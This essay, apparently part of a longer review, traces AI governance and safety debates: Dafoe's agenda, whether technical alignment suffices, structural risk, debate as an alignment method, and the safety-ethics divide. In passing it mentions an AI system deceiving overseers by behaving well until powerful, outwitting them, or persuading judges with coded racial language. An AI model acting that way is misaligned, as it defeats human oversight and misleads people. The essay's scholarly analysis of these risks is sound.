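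Later writers have kept much of Dafoe's structure. *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 literature review, also starts with the technical characteristics of AI and when different forms might arrive. Its stated aims include disentangling the field, a task Dafoe called the highest priority in 2018. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide for students, defines the subject as the local and global norms, laws, politics and institutions that will affect the social outcomes of AI. This is broader than Dafoe's definition of the problem, which is limited to advanced AI and global arrangements.

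Technical research has also become more important within governance. *Position* (2024) argues that some rules in the European Union, the United States and China depend on technical methods that do not yet exist. For example, a government can require developers to show that a system is safe, but the rule achieves little if nobody knows how to test for safety. Dafoe had asked for technical ways to verify agreements, but most of his chapters on technology were about understanding and predicting AI rather than building tools for regulators.

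The term "AI governance" now covers people with very different aims. In 2017, Dafoe told his Boston audience that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible. In 2025, MIRI's governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which argued for an international halt. Both positions fit Dafoe's 2018 definition of AI governance, because a treaty to stop building dangerous systems and an agency that sets standards for them are global institutions.

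## Whether a technical solution would be enough

Most people on both sides of the argument thought that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody worked out how to align it. That makes a technical solution necessary, but it does not show that a solution would be sufficient for a good outcome, or that the next researcher or donor would do the most good by working towards one. A person can hold any one of these three claims without the others.

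Suppose a good outcome requires both a way to align AI and institutions that ensure people use it well. The first has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time and the second a 50 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent. A donor who could raise either chance by two percentage points should fund technical research, because 0.22 × 0.5 is 11 per cent while 0.2 × 0.52 is only 10.4 per cent. But if institutions are so neglected that the same money would raise their chance by ten points, the donor should fund work on them instead, because 0.2 × 0.6 is 12 per cent. In both cases the donor funds only one kind of work while believing that both are necessary.

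### What people claimed before 2020

The least controversial claim was that a technical solution was necessary. Yudkowsky made it in 2004 and Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence*, while Dafoe listed misaligned AI among catastrophic risks. Critics such as Agar and Drexler mostly disputed how hard the problem was, or whether advanced AI had to take a form that posed it.

Few, if any, of these people thought a technical solution would be enough whatever else happened. Yudkowsky came closest to this view. If he was right about the first-mover effect, one friendly system could protect humanity from all later ones and settle most remaining problems, including political ones, so people would not have to solve them in advance. Bostrom shared part of this hope, but he treated the political problem as separate.

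People disagreed most about priorities. MIRI argued in 2013 that it had a comparative advantage in mathematics and that almost nobody else was doing the work. Dafoe made a similar case for governance, calling the possible effects of AI "strikingly neglected", partly because much of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. Both arguments could be right, because very few people were working on either subject.

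Dafoe claimed that the right institutions were plausibly close to sufficient, as well as close to necessary. He allowed that people might manage without them, but suggested this could take a "technical miracle". He did not explain what would count as one. It might be a safety method so easy to adopt and so obviously effective that even reckless competitors would use it, or a first system that handled all the remaining problems.

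Dafoe thanks Soares and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments, conversations or related work, but this does not show that they accepted his claim about institutions. He may have thanked some people only for what they had written, and he says that he wrote most of the text himself. His chapter on safety is better evidence of agreement. In it he lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the limits of testing among the "important insights" of early work on AI safety, and warns that a system might learn to outwit its overseers. He accepted much of the case that a technical solution was necessary, but disagreed about what else people would need.

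### Three cases in which the machines work

The control problem, as Bostrom defined it, would be solved if a system did exactly what its owner intended, even if the owner were a tyrant. The tyrant could use the system to find opponents and direct weapons against them. It would never refuse an order as a soldier might, so making it more reliable would make the regime more secure.

A supporter of the technical-first view can reply that an aligned system pursues beneficial goals, so a machine that serves a tyrant is not aligned. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, for example, was meant to serve everyone rather than its programmers. But a tyrant who can choose between such a system and an obedient one will build the obedient one. Someone has to be able to stop the tyrant, or at least find out which goals a machine has. Dafoe asks whether developers could separate a machine's objectives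 from its capabilities. Non-experts could then judge the objectives, and inspectors could check them without learning as many technical secrets. Separating the two would be a technical achievement, but it would help only where someone had the power to insist on an inspection.

In another case, researchers know how to make a system safe, but no company adopts the method because it is so expensive or slow that any company using it would lose to its competitors. Even a small disadvantage can deter companies, as a fatal crash in early 2018 showed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that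 an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

Better engineering might still have helped. If the brake had stopped the car only when it needed to, the engineers would have had less reason to disable it. A supporter of technical research could say that a method too burdensome for anyone to use is unfinished, and that researchers should reduce the burden. This is a good argument for more research, but a supporter who makes it also concedes that whether a solution is good enough depends on how fierce the competition is.

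Two states with nuclear weapons could still go to war even if their AI systems worked perfectly. Bostrom had warned that each side might strike first if submarines became easy to track. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might create this danger by helping a state track its rival's submarines, missiles and command systems. Even a state that wanted only to defend itself might then attack during a crisis.

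Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units if its rival strikes first and nothing if neither side attacks. While the rival can retaliate, the state would lose 95 by striking first, so it does better to strike only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If AI lets the state destroy most of the rival's missiles, it might lose only 40 by striking first, and the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Each government also knows that the other faces the same temptation, which makes an attack seem more likely. The resulting war might not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is, but it does not require any machine to misbehave or any leader to be malicious.

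The first aligned superintelligence might prevent all three outcomes if a careful project built it before a tyrant or a careless competitor built something else, if it was far enough ahead to protect everyone, and if it served people in general. Technical research can help with some of these conditions, but they also depend on who is building AI and how quickly. This solution is least likely to work in the case of the two states, because AI could upset the nuclear balance long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Governments that expect the first system to settle everything also have a strong reason to race for it. Dafoe warned that even the perception of such power could start a heavily funded race.

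### Full cooperation without a solution

The opposite case tests Dafoe's claim about institutions. In it, every government cooperates, a single project is developing advanced AI with no deadline, and everyone involved means well, but nobody knows how to align the system. If the project builds a superintelligence anyway, the cooperation does nothing to give it good goals.

The project could wait, and in that sense good institutions are enough to prevent the disaster. But its members would first have to recognise that they lacked a solution, and Dafoe himself asks whether people will be able to judge correctly what safety requires. A system that behaves well until it is powerful could deceive a united world as easily as a divided one. Waiting would also leave the world without the benefits of advanced AI, and Bostrom thought that giving up such technology permanently would be an existential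 catastrophe.

Dafoe's claim holds in this case if the right institutions are those that fund alignment research and refuse to build a superintelligence until that research succeeds. The claim that a technical solution is enough also holds in the other three cases if a solution must be affordable, serve everyone and arrive before its rivals. Each claim becomes easier to defend as its supporters broaden its terms to include more of the other side's work.

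### Safety and governance as exclusive categories

In a footnote to his agenda, Dafoe suggests that safety and governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories of the work needed to make AI beneficial, with safety covering the technical part and governance everything else. These categories are convenient for dividing a research budget or a university course, but the problems themselves do not separate into technical and non-technical ones.

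Dafoe mentions the idea of analysing encrypted data for evidence of crime, which might let a state search for criminals without anyone seeing the data in readable form. Cryptography is therefore part of the remedy for a political danger, since surveillance can support a dictatorship. He also suggests legal protection for whistleblowers as a possible response to the technical difficulty of making AI safe.

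Dafoe draws a different distinction in the same chapter, between accident risks and systemic risks. An accident risk comes from a particular AI system that somebody designed. A systemic risk emerges from many agents competing and cooperating, and AI may amplify it. His example is a nuclear war that nobody wanted, caused by AI changing the military situation faster than people can develop the understanding and institutions to cope. This distinction sorts harms by their causes, whereas the footnote sorts work by its methods, and Dafoe gives the technical field of AI safety the task of reducing "accident, misuse, and emergent risks". Someone who confuses the two distinctions might leave accidents to engineers and nuclear stability to diplomats, although each group needs the other.

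Dafoe also compares alignment with the problem of making companies serve the public. A company told to maximise profit may hide its losses, pollute the sea or cheat on an emissions test, even though it employs people with the common sense to know this is wrong. On this comparison, aligning a machine and regulating a company are versions of the same task, so the boundary between safety and governance seems less natural than it does in the footnote.

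Philosophers still disagree about where the boundary lies. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this view appealing, but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about the field. Under the simple view, work on a treaty against racing and a study of biased hiring software both count as safety research, and Dafoe's two categories overlap almost completely.

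### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, analysts commonly divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe objected that this division directed attention to the last step before the harm, either the machine that failed or the person who misused it. They added a third category, structural risk, which was their version of what Dafoe had called systemic risk. Technology can create such risk by changing people's incentives and circumstances, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

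They illustrate the idea with the railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, the interlocking timetables of the European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped to turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example does not prove the idea.

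Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the kinds of risk by asking what would have reduced the danger. With misuse, changing one person's motives or keeping the technology from them would have helped. With an accident, a more careful engineer would have helped. With a structural risk, changing any one person would have made little difference. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

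Existing competition, in turn, affects how people build and use AI. The Uber crash, their main example of this, also shows that the categories are hard to apply. A more cautious manager might have left the brake enabled and saved a life, so by their own test the crash was partly an accident, though someone could equally call it negligence. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggested that catastrophes caused by negligence might fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

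*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, accepts that structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse. It adds that the category will have vague boundaries if it is defined as risks with especially important structural causes. The overlap and vagueness are a problem for adding up the risks of each kind, but less of a problem for finding ways to prevent harm, since the same crash can be a reason for better software, stricter managers and new laws.

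Dafoe's slides on AI strategy, policy and governance, posted in 2019, list eight structural sources of risk, among them unclear responsibility, irreversible achievements and competitive incentives. Earlier, the slides list the same eight as reasons AI will be difficult to govern. If the conditions that create the risk also make it hard to govern, good intentions in a single company or country will achieve little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted countries to develop shared rules, which they said require agreement on the problem and on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor it, and political means to punish those who cross it. They found some encouragement in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both required states to recognize that they shared a risk even while they competed.

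### The human side of the technical problem

In the same month, Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, questioned the division from the technical side in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They accepted that the aim was to make AI do what people want, but pointed out that if machines learn this by asking people questions, the result depends on how well people answer. People have biases, lack specialised knowledge and cannot think through every complicated case. Mathematics and machine learning alone cannot show how much these weaknesses matter.

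One example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Asked where someone should go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had thought of neither point can still follow the argument. Proponents hope that lying is a losing strategy, because the opponent will expose it.

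Whether the hope is justified depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify whatever tendencies the judge started with. Judges who correct a bias when someone points it out might reach better answers than they could alone, but those who enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed might reach worse ones. A system could even learn to argue in coded racial language because this persuaded people. They proposed testing such questions without waiting for better AI, by having people play the part of the machines.

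Irving and Askell's "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" undermines the assumption that technical alignment research is only for mathematicians and programmers, but it leaves most of the strategic problem unsolved. They mainly discuss one person's values, because they think that case is already hard, and studying how human judges reason does not show how to restrain a tyrant. They also suggest that a machine facing a possibly catastrophic decision can usually fall back on doing nothing, since this is no worse than having no powerful AI. That is reasonable for a system acting alone, but doing nothing may be dangerous if a rival's system is about to attack.

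### Near-term and long-term concerns

Other researchers thought both views neglected people whom AI was already harming. A treaty on superintelligence or a theory of self-modifying agents would not address those harms. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people by gender. Irving and Askell report that several programs had an error rate of 1 per cent for white men but up to 34 per cent for black women.

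Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call one version of this criticism the distraction argument, which holds that concern with unlikely but enormous disasters takes talent, money and attention away from present harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. Researchers in AI ethics also tend to explain failures differently from safety researchers. They attribute a failure to an institution that has built old inequalities into software, rather than to a machine with the wrong objective, and they ask whose interests the objective represents.

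That question is as important for a superintelligence as for hiring software, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who speaks of "human values" as if everyone shared them. The claim about distraction is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the money and attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. Some work is also relevant to both present harms and future systems. Irving and Askell used the gender programs as evidence about alignment. Dafoe noted that after Google's software labelled images of black people as gorillas, the company removed the category, which he cited as an example of a fix that would not work for more advanced systems.

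Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that researchers concerned with near-term AI and those concerned with long-term AI should reconcile. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections deserved more attention. Both proposals make sense where the same rule or method would help with near-term and long-term harms. But a donor who can fund only one must still choose between an audit of today's software and research that will matter only if someone builds a superintelligence.

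Dafoe moved some way in this direction. His 2019 slides list privacy, fairness and accountability alongside safety and alignment, all under the heading "Politics of Algorithms". He added that competition, especially between great powers, makes many of these problems worse.

### What studies of the field have found

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the community that developed these ideas as drawing on concern for the long-term future and on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. It argues that the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions support each other and turn shared moral beliefs into claims about AI that then influence companies and governments. Money helped the community grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund connected with the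 cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

Such a study can show how people come to share assumptions, and why an outsider should be careful about counting their agreement as independent evidence, but not whether the assumptions are true. Treating everyone as one community also makes it easy to miss their disagreements over what to study and fund. The worry about machines escaping human control is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, decades before effective altruism existed. A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, complained that the paper's introduction had no clear main point, but that complaint did not address the paper's argument.

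Open Philanthropy funded proponents of both views, including MIRI, FHI and Dafoe's group GovAI. GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects. Sharing a funder may have encouraged people to describe their work in similar terms, but they still disagreed.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers working outside universities escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Academic computer science may have constraints of its own. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports an argument by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what can appear in its mainstream publications.

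Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and recorded who had written papers together. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

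They also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, which makes the division look less severe. Their method depends on vocabulary, so two papers on the same problem may fall on different sides because one uses the term robustness and the other fairness. The study also does not measure the division between the technical-first and strategic views. It begins in 2020 and covers only conference papers, whereas Dafoe's agenda and much of MIRI's early work appeared as reports from their own institutes.
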